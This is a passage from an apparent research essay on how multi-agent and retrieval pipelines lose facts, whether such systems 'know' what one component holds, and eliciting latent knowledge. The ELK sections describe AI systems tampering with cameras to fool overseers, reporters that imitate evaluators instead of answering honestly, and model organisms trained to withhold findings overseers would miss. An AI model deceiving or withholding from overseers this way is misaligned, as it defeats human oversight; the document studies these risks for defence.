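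Memory may explain some failures in human groups. Lightle and colleagues mention two possible causes from earlier research: people may have too much to remember, and they may more easily recall facts that favour their initial choice. Forgetting is a less likely cause on HiddenBench because each agent's prompt contained the earlier messages. If a long discussion triggers compaction, the summary could drop a fact that only one agent had mentioned, but these experiments didn't test that.

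### Larger groups, dissenters and structured discussion

Adding agents is a poor remedy. On HiddenBench, discussion raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 34.8 points in groups of three and by 0.6 points in groups of seven. (Groups of different sizes worked on different tasks, and there were only five tasks for groups of seven, so size may not explain the whole drop.)

Instructing one of the four agents to disagree raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. When a model already pools facts well, constant objections may only waste time.

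Structured discussion was more dependable. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives one reason the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before it votes. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a third model tested this way, accuracy rose from 4.3% to 74.3%. The harness can run this procedure without a record of which facts are private.

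### Consilience

Consilience, the system that Babu and colleagues developed, adjusts the discussion as it goes. Each round has four steps:

1. Every agent reports a probability for each possible answer.
2. A controller scores the state of the discussion. The score gets worse with uncertainty, disagreement, repetition, length and confident agreement on little evidence, and better with new evidence.
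3. The controller proposes an action. It can challenge the leading answer, ask a dissenter to explain, ask for new evidence, or invite a quiet agent to contribute. Some versions can also end the discussion and call a vote.
4. The harness picks a speaker. Challenges and requests for explanation go to the agent whose probabilities differ most from the group's average, and the other requests go to the agent that has spoken least.

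The calibration comes between the last two steps. From the same point in the discussion, the harness tries every permitted action and measures the proposed action's *regret*, which is how much worse it scores than the best action. Babu and colleagues recorded this regret for each round of their practice runs and set a threshold. With 39 practice runs and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 36th smallest regret. If new discussions resemble the practice runs, a proposal will fall within the threshold at least 90% of the time. When a proposal exceeds the threshold, the harness substitutes the action with the lowest regret.

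This guarantee covers only one step of the discussion and the controller's own score. It doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because a group that confidently agrees on the wrong option can still score well. Trying four actions with four agents also takes at least 20 model calls per round, since each action requires one message and four updated sets of probabilities. After trying them all, the harness could use the best one without a threshold.

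Consilience's best controller, a set of fixed rules, averaged 83% on HiddenBench across 12 models, compared with 26% for agents that took turns and about 70% for agents that had all the facts but no discussion. Having all the facts evidently doesn't guarantee the highest score, because models can overlook facts in a long prompt.

The calibration seems to have contributed little to this. For the same 12 models, the published scores average 83.0% with the calibrated check and 82.4% without it for the rule-based controller, and the other three controllers also differ by only about a point or less. (The two sets of tests may have used different selections of tasks.)

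Much of the gain may come from the prompts. Consilience's prompts label each agent's private facts as "visible only to you" and instruct agents to say when their evidence rules out an option. HiddenBench's own prompts do neither. Removing any one type of action lowered accuracy by at most 4.6 points on average, which suggests that no single type was essential.

Results are mixed on when agents should stop talking. In one test with Qwen3-8B, the harness chose at random among the actions that met the threshold. Two controllers whose discussions lasted almost ten rounds were right 82.75% of the time, while two that stopped after about three and five rounds were right 64.5% and 63.0% of the time. But on travel-planning tasks, the version that could call an early vote did best, with 66.8%. Babu and colleagues suggest that continuing the discussion in those tasks can reinforce a wrong answer after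 the relevant evidence has been shared.

### Planted facts and deployed systems

HiddenBench includes only tasks where the shared facts mislead, so its 30.1% average is not an estimate of how often deployed systems fail. Many questions have no hidden profile, and a group that relies on shared facts will usually answer those correctly.

When a hidden profile arises, there is little reason to expect common designs for agent teams to handle it well. *What Do Agents Communicate?* (Chun and Ahmed, 2026) examined 41,330 conversations on ordinary benchmarks, where every agent saw the same question. Most messages contained an answer and some reasoning. In two designs where agents revise their answers after reading each other's, about 1% of messages or fewer referred to another agent's reasoning or answer on question-answering tasks. Agents without private facts have less reason to examine each other's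 messages, but a developer could easily reuse such a design where the sources are divided among the agents.

A version of the hoist case shows how that might happen. One agent reads service bulletins and finds that hoists made before 2019 are now limited to 400 kg. Another reads purchase records and finds that the technician's hoist dates from 2017. Both have also read brochures that give the limit as 500 kg. Neither agent can tell from its own documents that the technician's hoist is limited to 400 kg, but they can work it out by combining what each found.

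This system has one advantage over HiddenBench because its harness tracks which agent read which source and can ask each agent for what only it has seen. But the purchase records may be thousands of lines long, and the agent reading them needs a question from the other agent before it can pick out the relevant fact, as in Chu and Shen's error-code task.

The facts in HiddenBench are also all true and meant to matter, whereas a real agent's private fact may be wrong. When Pappu and colleagues instructed one team member to sabotage the ranking, the team's results hardly suffered, possibly because the other agents diluted its views as they had diluted the expert's. A protocol that gives more weight to facts that only one agent holds could weaken that protection, and a test in which every private fact is true would not detect the harm.

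## Does the whole system know what one component holds?

The hoist pipeline retrieved a notice lowering the limit to 400 kg, then told the technician it was 500 kg. Whether the pipeline *knew* the lower limit depends on what knowledge requires. Logicians and philosophers have several accounts of how a group, or a person with a tool, can know something, and they lead to different conclusions in this case. Most of these accounts concern people, so applying them to software takes some interpretation.

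### Distributed knowledge

The broadest account of group knowledge is what logicians call *distributed knowledge*, which covers whatever a group's members could deduce by pooling their facts. In an example from *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995), Alice knows that Bob loves either Carol or Susan, and Charlie knows that Bob doesn't love Carol. Together they have distributed knowledge that Bob loves Susan, although neither of them knows it.

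The members can also be machine parts, and Fagin and colleagues find it useful to ascribe knowledge "even to wires". In their sense, an agent knows whatever is true in every situation consistent with its information. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, call this an external, information-based notion, which an observer can apply to a component that has no thoughts.

In the hoist case, the lower limit follows from two facts: the notice exists, and the manufacturer's notices override its older manuals. Suppose the retriever's output establishes the first fact and the answering model learned the second in training. There are four possible situations.

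| Notice exists | Notices override manuals | True limit | Who can rule this out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 400 kg | Neither |
| Yes | No | 500 kg | The answering model |
| No | Yes | 500 kg | The retriever |
| No | No | 500 kg | Both |

Each component alone leaves open a situation in which the limit is 500 kg, so neither knows the true limit. Only the first row survives when an observer combines their information. Formally, let *P*ᵢ(*s*) be the set of situations that agent *i* can't rule out when the actual situation is *s*. The group has distributed knowledge of *e* in *s* when

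*P*₁(*s*) ∩ *P*₂(*s*) ∩ … ∩ *P*ₙ(*s*) ⊆ *e*,

meaning that *e* is true in every situation that no member can rule out.

The nineteen documents that give 500 kg don't change this result, because nobody can know something false. The retriever can know that a brochure contains the figure "500 kg", but not that the limit is 500 kg.

None of this means that any component can report the lower limit, because the pipeline may have no component that combines the information as the observer does. Fagin and colleagues compare distributed knowledge to what a "wise man" would know if he knew everything each member knows. No component in the hoist pipeline has that knowledge. Groups in hidden profile experiments often fail to pool their facts even when they can talk.

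Pooling might not be enough either. Under the definition, agents know everything that follows from their information, however hard it is to work out. But as Fagin and colleagues note, a real agent has to compute what it knows before it can act on it. A model with both facts in its prompt could still fail to draw the conclusion.

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, describe communication as transforming a system's state of knowledge. For example, passing the notice to the answering model would turn distributed knowledge into knowledge that one component has.

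Distributed knowledge is too lenient a standard for judging a pipeline. A pipeline that delivers the notice and one that drops it at rank 12 have the same distributed knowledge of the limit. Adding a member to a group never reduces its distributed knowledge. If the document store counts as a member, the pipeline has distributed knowledge of everything that follows from the facts in millions of passages, most of which it will never retrieve. The concept is better suited to identifying what a different design could have recovered from the same components.

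### Otto's notebook

A stricter account requires the information to be available for use. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who carries a notebook everywhere and writes what he learns in it. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. They argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people.

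They list four features that make this plausible. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can easily get the information in it, and he automatically accepts what he finds. He also consciously endorsed each entry in the past, though they consider it arguable whether belief requires this. The table applies the first three features to the hoist notice, with the answering model in Otto's place.

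| Feature | Stored but not retrieved | Ranked 12th | In the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulted before acting | No | No | Yes |
| Easy to get at | Only if a search finds it | No | Yes |
| Accepted once found | Untested | Untested | Often, but not always |

The pipeline consults the store before every answer, so the store resembles Otto's notebook, but a single document in it may never reach the model. Clark and Chalmers concede that there might be a problem if the notebook were often unavailable when Otto needed it, because the information couldn't guide his actions. The notice at rank 12 is likewise unavailable when it is needed, so it can't guide the answer.

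The five documents in the prompt do much better, even though they are wrong. Clark and Chalmers also describe Twin Otto, whose notebook mistakenly puts the museum on 51st Street. He believes this and walks there. By the same reasoning, the hoist pipeline would count as believing the limit is 500 kg.

Even Otto may not meet the standard. Pritchard (2022), in *Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge*, doubts that looking things up in a notebook is as fluent as remembering them, and worries that a lower standard would include far too many uses of technology. A document store that the model reaches only through other software is a weaker candidate than the notebook.

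### Digital Andy

Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) examine this question in *ChatGPT, extended* using a real RAG system. They built Digital Andy from 58 of Clark's publications to answer questions about his philosophy. They split the text into 7,931 paragraphs and, separately, into 1,086 longer sections. For each question, a program called the Digital Andy App retrieved either the 20 best paragraphs or the five best sections and put them into a prompt for GPT-3.5.

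One of Clark's books mentions his cat, Lolo. When the app searched by paragraph, it found the passage, and the model answered a question about the cat. When the app searched by section, it retrieved nothing about Lolo, and the model failed to recognise that Clark had a cat. The passage was in the database both times, so its presence there isn't enough to show whether the system knew about the cat.

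Smart and colleagues consider two reasons to deny that Digital Andy has an extended memory. One is that the model had apparently learned some of Clark's work in training. When retrieval was off and the model was told to impersonate Clark, some of its answers were nearly as good. They don't think this matters much, since a woman with a good memory could still rely on a notebook. It would matter if the model ignored the retrieved text, because then the database would play no part in its answers.

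The more serious problem is that the model doesn't start the search. Otto decides to open his notebook, but the app runs Digital Andy's search and the model only receives the results. Smart and colleagues conclude that Digital Andy is not an extended system, although they add that this is the lead author's view and that the three of them disagree about how much the problem matters. They think a model that decides for itself when to search could avoid the problem.

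They also ask why the app should count as part of the model's extended system when the model could equally be part of the app's. The app receives the question, runs the search, calls the model and returns the answer. In the hoist pipeline, the harness does all this. If the harness takes Otto's place, it has easy access to the notice at rank 12 and the verifier's score, since it handles both the full ranked list and the score. But it follows fixed rules and accepts no claim about hoists as true, so it is a poor candidate to hold beliefs about them.

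### Knowledge that no member has

Another approach treats the group itself as the thing that thinks or knows. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied navigation teams on US Navy ships. Some crew members took bearings on landmarks, another recorded them, and another drew them as lines on a chart to find the ship's position. Hutchins treated the whole team and its instruments as one system that computes the position, an approach known as *distributed cognition*.

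This description fits a pipeline well. The notice was an intermediate result that the pipeline didn't use to produce its answer. But describing how a system computes an answer doesn't establish what the system knows. The navigation team would still compute a position if one of its bearings were wrong.

The philosopher Alexander Bird argues that science can know something that no living scientist knows. In a 2010 paper, he imagined Dr N., who publishes a discovery in a neglected field. Years later, everyone who knew of the result, including Dr N., has died or forgotten it, and then a researcher finds the paper through an index. Bird holds that science knew the result all along because anyone who needed it could have found it. Bird (2014), in *When Is There a Group That Knows?*, draws on distributed cognition and Durkheim's sociology to explain when a collection of people forms a group that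 can know things.

On this view, the company that filed the notice probably knows the lower limit, since any employee could look it up. It is less clear whether the pipeline knows it, because the answering model needed the notice and had no way to request it.

Lackey's first of two objections to Bird, in *Socially Extended Knowledge* (2014), is that knowledge has to be able to guide what a group does and asserts, and a forgotten paper can't guide anything. The community is only *in a position to know* Dr N.'s result. The pipeline is in a similar position, except that it also asserted the opposite.

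Her second objection concerns *defeaters*, reasons for doubt that can take knowledge away. If every living scientist had good reason to think Dr N.'s result false, it would be odd to say that science still knew it, but a view based on what is in the library seems to imply this. The hoist case has something similar, because all five documents in the prompt count against 400 kg. (Defenders of Bird answer that philosophers already have ways of handling defeaters for individuals, and that these work for groups too.)

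Other philosophers accept that knowledge must connect with action but deny that any individual has to have the information. A group can build a device that stores a result and sends it where it's needed, then act on the result without anyone reading it. This view fits software better than Lackey's, but the system still wouldn't count as knowing what the notice says, because the pipeline never sent the notice to the answering model.

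*Nonreductive group knowledge revisited* takes a middle position, arguing that some group knowledge can't be reduced to what the members know but still depends on facts about them. On this view, two groups whose members were alike in every respect would know the same things, even if their libraries differed. The position wasn't designed to settle whether a ranked list counts as a fact about a "member" of a pipeline.

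Pritchard asks defenders of group knowledge to show that the concept is needed. When a research team makes a discovery, it may be enough to say that individual scientists know the result, either with their colleagues' help or with their colleagues' work as part of their own extended thinking. He treats knowledge as a success significantly due to the knower's own abilities. If the pipeline had answered "400 kg", one could ask whether to credit the model or the whole pipeline. But it answered "500 kg", which is false, so there is no success to credit to either.

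### The verdicts compared

The table compares the accounts on four cases. "Accessible record" is Bird's view and "able to guide action" is Lackey's requirement.

| Case | Distributed knowledge | Extended mind (model as Otto) | Accessible record | Able to guide action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice stored, never retrieved | Only if the store is a component | No | Yes, for the company | No |
| Notice ranked 12th | Yes | No | Yes, for the company | No |
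| Notice in the prompt, ignored | Yes | No | Yes, for the company | Arguably |
| Verifier's score of 0.55, unreported | Yes | No | Only if staff can find it in a log | Yes, in part |

The third row shows a weakness in the extended mind account. If ignored text isn't part of the model's memory, a model that read the notice and ignored it gets the same verdict as one that never received it, even though the first had everything it needed to answer correctly. Lackey's requirement distinguishes the two cases better, because the notice could have guided the answer once it was in the prompt.

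The score differs from the correction because it expresses a doubt. On the logical account, the pipeline knows that the verifier gave the draft 0.55, but it doesn't follow that the draft is wrong or that the limit is 400 kg. The score did guide an action, though, since the harness compared it with 0.5 and released the answer. So there is a stronger case that the pipeline knew about the doubt than about the correction, even though the technician's answer mentioned neither.

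### Ignorance, error or lack of candour

The choice of account affects what kind of failure the omission was. If the pipeline didn't know the corrected, lower limit, its answer was an error. If it did know, the answer looks more like a failure of candour, and someone might accuse the system of hiding the truth.

That accusation requires more than knowledge in the logician's sense. In a review of Lackey's later book on groups, Hyska (2023) explains that lying requires the ability to believe and assert, so anyone who denies that groups have beliefs must also deny that a group can be responsible for lying. An overseer might still ascribe beliefs to a whole computation because doing so helps to check it, but nothing in the hoist run resembles a belief in the 400 kg figure that the answer concealed. "Ignorance and error" better describes the case of the demoted notice. When the notice is in the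 prompt and the model leaves it out of the answer, the charge of poor candour is more plausible, though the model may have overlooked it.

Withholding the score is a more ordinary failure of candour, and the designers are responsible for it. They decided that the harness would use the score to release answers and that users wouldn't see it.

Lackey thinks that holding groups accountable requires judging what they know and believe, as Nagel (2023) reports in *New frontiers in epistemic evaluation*. In the hoist pipeline, much of the responsibility lies with people whether or not the pipeline knows anything, because they chose to keep five documents, set the threshold at 0.5 and gave the model no way to request more. Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent picks its own searches, because its designers set the tools and limits but didn't decide which document to skip.

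The company that runs the assistant is in a different position from the software. If Bird is right, the company knew the lower limit because the notice was in its files, and it can't excuse the wrong answer by saying that the notice never reached the answering model.

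## Can the knowledge of the whole system be elicited?

The hoist pipeline held a notice and a doubtful score that the technician never saw, whether or not it counts as having known the lower limit. A developer could try to recover such information by adding a component that answers questions about what the other components hold. This is hard even for a single model, a problem researchers have studied since 2021.

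### A diamond, a camera and two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), sets out the problem using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system's *predictor* takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people, then carries them out.

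Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look good. But to predict that footage correctly, the predictor presumably has to represent the tampering in some form, so it contains information that would change people's judgement of the plan.

Christiano and colleagues propose to recover this fact by training a *reporter*, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can supply reliable training answers only for scenes they understand, but they hope the reporter will also answer honestly about harder ones.

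Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal picture into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the room.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions.

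On easy scenes people answer correctly, so both reporters give the same answers and the data doesn't favour the translator. If people make mistakes in the training answers, the simulator even scores better, because it reproduces them. But when tampering fools the camera, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is still there.

In one attempted fix, a person operates the vault, tries to fool onlookers, and labels the scene using their own knowledge of the trick. A reporter that imitates the onlookers would fail this training. But a reporter would pass if it simulated a more thorough onlooker who checks for every trick a person could think of, and it would still miss tricks that no person could think of.

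ARC rejects a training method if anyone can describe a plausible case where it fails. The argument therefore shows that training could produce the simulator, not that it usually would.

### What a reporter for a pipeline has to read

Christiano and colleagues note that a more realistic vault system could contain several learned models. They would want to elicit what each one knows, but they leave this case out because they don't think it changes the basic picture.

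After each run of a pipeline, a reporter should be able to answer questions such as "Did any component receive or produce something that would change this answer?" Much of the relevant information is readable text that needs no decoding, but it is scattered across several components.

| Where the information is | Hoist example | What the reporter has to read |
|---|---|---|
| Logged text | The notice at rank 12 | The retriever's full output, from before the harness dropped anything |
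| Numerical scores | The verifier's 0.55 | The score, the threshold and a description of what the score measures |
| Internal states | A conflict that the answering model detected but didn't mention | The model's internal activity, with some way to interpret it |

Text is the easiest of these if the log contains it. Sehgal and colleagues found that an ordinary log records what the harness delivered rather than what the tool produced.

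Suppose two runs differ only in a passage that the harness deleted before it wrote the log. In one run the passage lowers the limit to 400 kg, and in the other it confirms 500 kg. The logs are identical, so a reporter that reads only the log gives the same answer for both runs. That answer can't be right for both, and more training won't change that. The developer has to save each component's output before the harness cuts it. Failing that, the log should record how much text the harness removed, so that the reporter can report that something is missing.

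The text of a search query doesn't show how confident the agent was in it, so the harness has to record the agent's probabilities when it generates the query.

Text logs are least useful when components exchange internal states. *SkillMem* (2026) builds on a system where agents with roles such as planner and critic pass on their KV caches, and only the last agent writes an answer. A text log of that system would contain none of the critic's objections unless the last agent repeated them.

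Researchers have methods for reading internal states. *MechELK* (2026), for example, proposes locating the internal features linked to a fact, verifying that they affect what the model expresses, and then using them to elicit the fact. The method is for a single language model, so a pipeline would need something similar for every model in the chain and for whatever passes between them.

### A reporter that repeats the answer

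A pipeline's reporter could go wrong in a simpler way than the human simulator, by learning to repeat the final answer. Suppose a developer trains the reporter on 1,000 runs with the question "What limit do the pipeline's records support?" If the pipeline answered correctly every time, a reporter that copies the answer and one that reads the records would both get perfect scores. On the hoist run, the first would report the 500 kg in the answer, and the second would report the 400 kg in the records.

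The developer can expose the copier by adding a genuine correction in 50 of the runs, making sure the reranker drops it, and using the corrected limit as the training answer. The copier would then get those 50 wrong.

This is much like having the vault's operator label their own tricks, and it has a similar gap. The reporter may learn to find only what a careful person would find in the same records. That is enough for text, because a careful person with the full ranked list would find the notice, but not for internal states, because planting a document gives the developer no reliable label for what a model detected when it processed the document.

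### Ascription universality

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano asks what an overseer would have to know about a computation to be better informed than the computation is. His proposed standard, *ascription universality*, roughly requires the overseer to have all the knowledge that anyone could reasonably ascribe to the computation.

One can find out what the overseer believes by asking it. The computation might not answer questions, so the definition allows any reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to it. For example, one could assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its moves which positions it treats as lost. One could also look at how an output depends on the facts. If a program outputs 1 for a prime number and would have output 0 if the number were not prime, one might conclude that it "knows" the number is prime. One can also ascribe beliefs to just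 part of a computation. The main restriction is that the method of ascription must not itself do the difficult reasoning it attributes to the computation.

To compare the two sets of beliefs, Christiano uses a third party's point of view. Let 𝔼 be an observer's expectations, 𝔼₁ the overseer's and 𝔼₂ the ones ascribed to the computation. The overseer *dominates* the computation if, for every bounded quantity *X* and every suitably simple fact Φ about 𝔼₁ and 𝔼₂,

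𝔼[*X* | Φ] = 𝔼[𝔼₁[*X*] | Φ].

This means that an observer who learned both estimates would use the overseer's. No fixed overseer can dominate every computation, so the definition lets the overseer grow with the complexity of what it oversees. A family of overseers is universal if, for every computation, the matching overseer dominates every set of beliefs one could reasonably ascribe to that computation.

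The definition handles a system of several parts quite well. Judged by its output, the hoist pipeline as a whole believes that the limit is 500 kg. But the retriever arguably believes that it is 400 kg if we go by how its output depends on the facts, since it would not have listed the notice if the manufacturer hadn't lowered the limit. The definition doesn't require us to choose between these two beliefs, because the overseer has to dominate both.

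Suppose an overseer reads only the answer and the five documents in the prompt, and estimates 500 kg. An observer who learned that the retriever's list pointed to 400 kg would probably trust the list over the overseer, so this overseer fails the test. An overseer that read all 20 documents and estimated 400 kg would pass the test on this question.

Conclusions that no component has drawn are a harder case. The 400 kg limit, for example, follows from the service bulletin and the purchase record, which two agents held separately. A method that ascribed the limit to the pair would arguably be combining the facts for them, so the definition doesn't clearly require the overseer to know it. An overseer that had taken in both facts would still be well placed to work it out. Christiano does, however, want the standard to cover beliefs that emerge in a large group of people as ideas compete and spread.

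Christiano calls the definition preliminary, and "reasonable" is still defined only informally. The standard also depends on the observer, because a universal overseer has to know everything the observer knows. So an overseer that satisfies the technician might not satisfy the manufacturer's engineers.

The post doesn't offer a working overseer either. One suggestion is a debate between AI systems that can inspect a transcript of the computation, or that share a neural network's weights and internal activity. Christiano doubts that any of the practical suggestions would be universal without further mechanisms. If a pipeline's transcript left out deleted text, it couldn't be used to answer questions about that text.

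### What the impossibility result rules out

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns ARC's informal argument into theorems. It represents training as a causal diagram that links facts about the world, an agent's answer, an evaluator's judgement and a reward. An answer is *honest* if it gives the value the agent considers most probable. A fact is *latent* if the evaluator can't observe it directly. The evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess.

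One theorem covers evaluators that make mistakes during training. If the agent can learn to predict those mistakes, every agent that performs optimally in training is dishonest, because it gives the evaluator's answer instead of its own. This could easily happen in a pipeline. Suppose the reporter reads the full tool results, but the evaluator sees only what the harness delivered and believes that nothing important was missing. The reporter would then earn the most reward by saying the same.

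The main theorem applies even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training. It assumes that the evaluator would make mistakes outside training, and that the training method doesn't favour any one of the agents that perform optimally on the training data. Such a method may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator. The proof compares the goal of giving the true answer with the goal of matching the evaluator. Both lead to the same behaviour in training, so the method can't distinguish them, but they lead to different answers when the evaluator is wrong.

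The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It shows that methods that judge an agent only by its behaviour cannot guarantee an honest agent, but it does not show how likely training is to go wrong. A method that produced an honest agent 99 times out of 100 would be consistent with the theorem.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that every question asks for the value of some variable, that the agent and its developers think in terms of the same variables, and that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes. The theorem about mistaken evaluators also requires, among other technical conditions, that the agent's answer affect only its reward. Elicitation would probably be harder without shared variables, because the agent might have no concept that matches the question.

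Friedl and colleagues do not discuss pipelines, but their framework suggests when access to the components' records would help. A latent fact can become observable. Astronomers inferred that Neptune existed from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. A complete log could likewise make the hoist notice observable. An evaluator with the log can always check whether the retriever returned a document that gives a different limit. The evaluator never makes a mistake on that question, so the main theorem doesn't apply to it.

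Such a question hardly needs a trained reporter, though, because anyone could search the log. The log is less useful for determining whether the notice applies to this particular hoist, and it can't show whether the answering model detected the conflict. Saving the model's internal states wouldn't by itself make them readable. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that sends laser-scanner data to a person who can see every point but can't interpret the pattern. Someone inspecting a saved KV cache would have much the same problem.

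A training method could also avoid the theorem by preferring honest agents to others that perform equally well. It might do this by using interpretability tools to compare an agent's answers with its internal states, and Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability-based feedback as future work. This would work only if the tools read those states correctly. Full records therefore avoid the theorem for much of what a pipeline holds as text and scores, but not for what it holds only in its models' internal states.

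### Provenance traces with evidence removed

A provenance trace records which sources went into an answer. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, add a test of whether each source had any effect. Their system deletes one retrieved document at a time, generates the answer again and calculates

influence = 0.8 × (change in the answer's words) + 0.2 × (change in its citations),

where each change runs from 0 (none) to 1 (no overlap). It then compares these scores with the citations. A document can be cited and influential, cited without much influence, influential but uncited, or neither.

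The reported test covers one question, whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered that both were American and cited the right two documents. Seven of the ten documents in its prompt were influential but uncited, and one of the two it cited fell below the influence threshold.

These labels may exaggerate the differences. The average influence was 0.97 out of 1, so even the lowest-scoring document must have scored at least 0.65. Deleting almost any document apparently changed most of the words in the answer, but not necessarily its meaning. The threshold also depends on the median score for each question, so a document can count as weak just because others scored higher. Faizan and Alharthi turned the deletion test off for their main run of 7,405 questions because it would have required about 11 model calls per question.

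Deleting documents would also miss the notice's influence in the hoist case, because the notice was never in the prompt. Only adding it, as in the counterfactual test, would reveal its effect. Deleting one of the five documents that give 500 kg would probably not change the answer either, because the other four would still support it.

### An adviser that only asks questions

In *Socrates*, Vrabac, Hebbar and colleagues (2026) tried to draw out knowledge by asking questions. A "Scientist" agent, running on Claude Haiku, had six hours to build prediction models for a machine-learning competition. Before each experiment, it described its plan to an adviser, a second agent that could ask questions but could not use tools, state facts or recommend anything. The Scientist could run the experiment only after the adviser approved.

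For comparison, the Scientist also worked alone and with a second agent that offered only general encouragement. The table shows how much better or worse the final test score was with the questioning adviser.

| Task | Compared with working alone | Compared with encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| Icebergs in radar images | +10.5% | +8.9% |
| RNA degradation | +24.4% | +4.7% |
| Ventilator pressure | +44.4% | −4.5% |
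| Contact between American football players | +195.4% | +8.8% |
| Smartphone positioning | +4.8% | +0.2% |

The adviser produced the best of the three scores on four of the five tasks. In the football task, the Scientist working alone tuned a cutoff on the same data it used to check its results, and its score fell from 0.557 on that data to 0.198 on the test. The adviser asked who had chosen the cutoff and how, and the Scientist corrected the method.

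The average gain over working alone was 55.9%, but it drops to 21% without the football task. The average gain over encouragement was only 3.6%. Each figure comes from a single run. When Vrabac and colleagues repeated the Scientist-only condition ten times on the positioning task, the standard deviation was 15.5% of the mean, so differences of a few percent could easily be due to chance. The evidence that a second agent helps is stronger than the evidence that questions help more than encouragement.

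They also don't establish that the adviser elicited knowledge the Scientist already had. In one discussion, the adviser asked about a gap between two scores, and the Scientist then learned by running an analysis that 512 of its 963 input features were useless. Unlike the Scientist, the adviser also remembered earlier sessions and could mention past failures in its questions. Still, a pipeline could use the same approach before it answers. Even a general question such as "Does any document you received give a different figure?" would have brought up the hoist notice if the harness had put it to a component that had read all 20 documents.

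### What a test of a whole pipeline would measure

The components in these experiments had no incentive to withhold information. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) built a testbed for the opposite case in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, using a model trained to withhold findings that its overseer would probably miss. They argue that such a model should withhold selectively, resist elicitation and demonstrably retain what it withholds.

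None of these studies tests whether a reporter can recover the information held in a whole pipeline. A limited search of recent papers found no experiment that does, although one may well exist.

Such a test could start by planting a fact in a known place, such as below the reranker's cutoff, in text that the harness deletes, or in a document that the answering model reads but doesn't use. The fact should be invented, such as a limit of 387 kg, so that the reporter can't supply it from memory. The experimenters would then use the counterfactual test to confirm that losing the fact had changed the answer. When testing internal states, they would also need to check that the model still retains the fact, perhaps by asking the model directly. Otherwise a reporter might fail only because there was nothing left to find.

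The reporter would then examine the same runs with increasing access:

1. The question and the final answer.
2. The ordinary log.
3. Every component's output before any cuts.
4. The components' scores and probabilities as well.
5. The models' internal states as well.

The improvement from each level to the next would measure how much that type of record helps. A reporter that only repeats the final answer would recover nothing at any level. To check that a better reporter was reading the records, the experimenters could change only the number in the planted fact, from 387 to 412. The number in its report should then change to 412 as well.

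The test also needs runs with nothing to find, and runs where the planted document is about a different hoist. These would measure the false alarm rate, which matters a lot if real losses are rare. Suppose a reporter detects 70% of losses and raises a false alarm in 10% of other runs. If 20 of every 1,000 runs contain a loss, it will detect 14 of them and raise 98 false alarms, so only one alert in eight will be correct.

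A reporter trained only on facts that people can find in the logs should be tested on facts held only in internal states. On new facts from the logs, it might do just as well whether it had learned to translate what the components hold or to imitate a person reading the logs. The test on internal-state facts could show which it had learned.

Some runs should also split the fact between two components, as with the bulletin and the purchase record. A reporter that fails on these runs may have missed one half, or found both but not combined them. Giving it both halves directly, as in HiddenBench's control, would help tell these failures apart.
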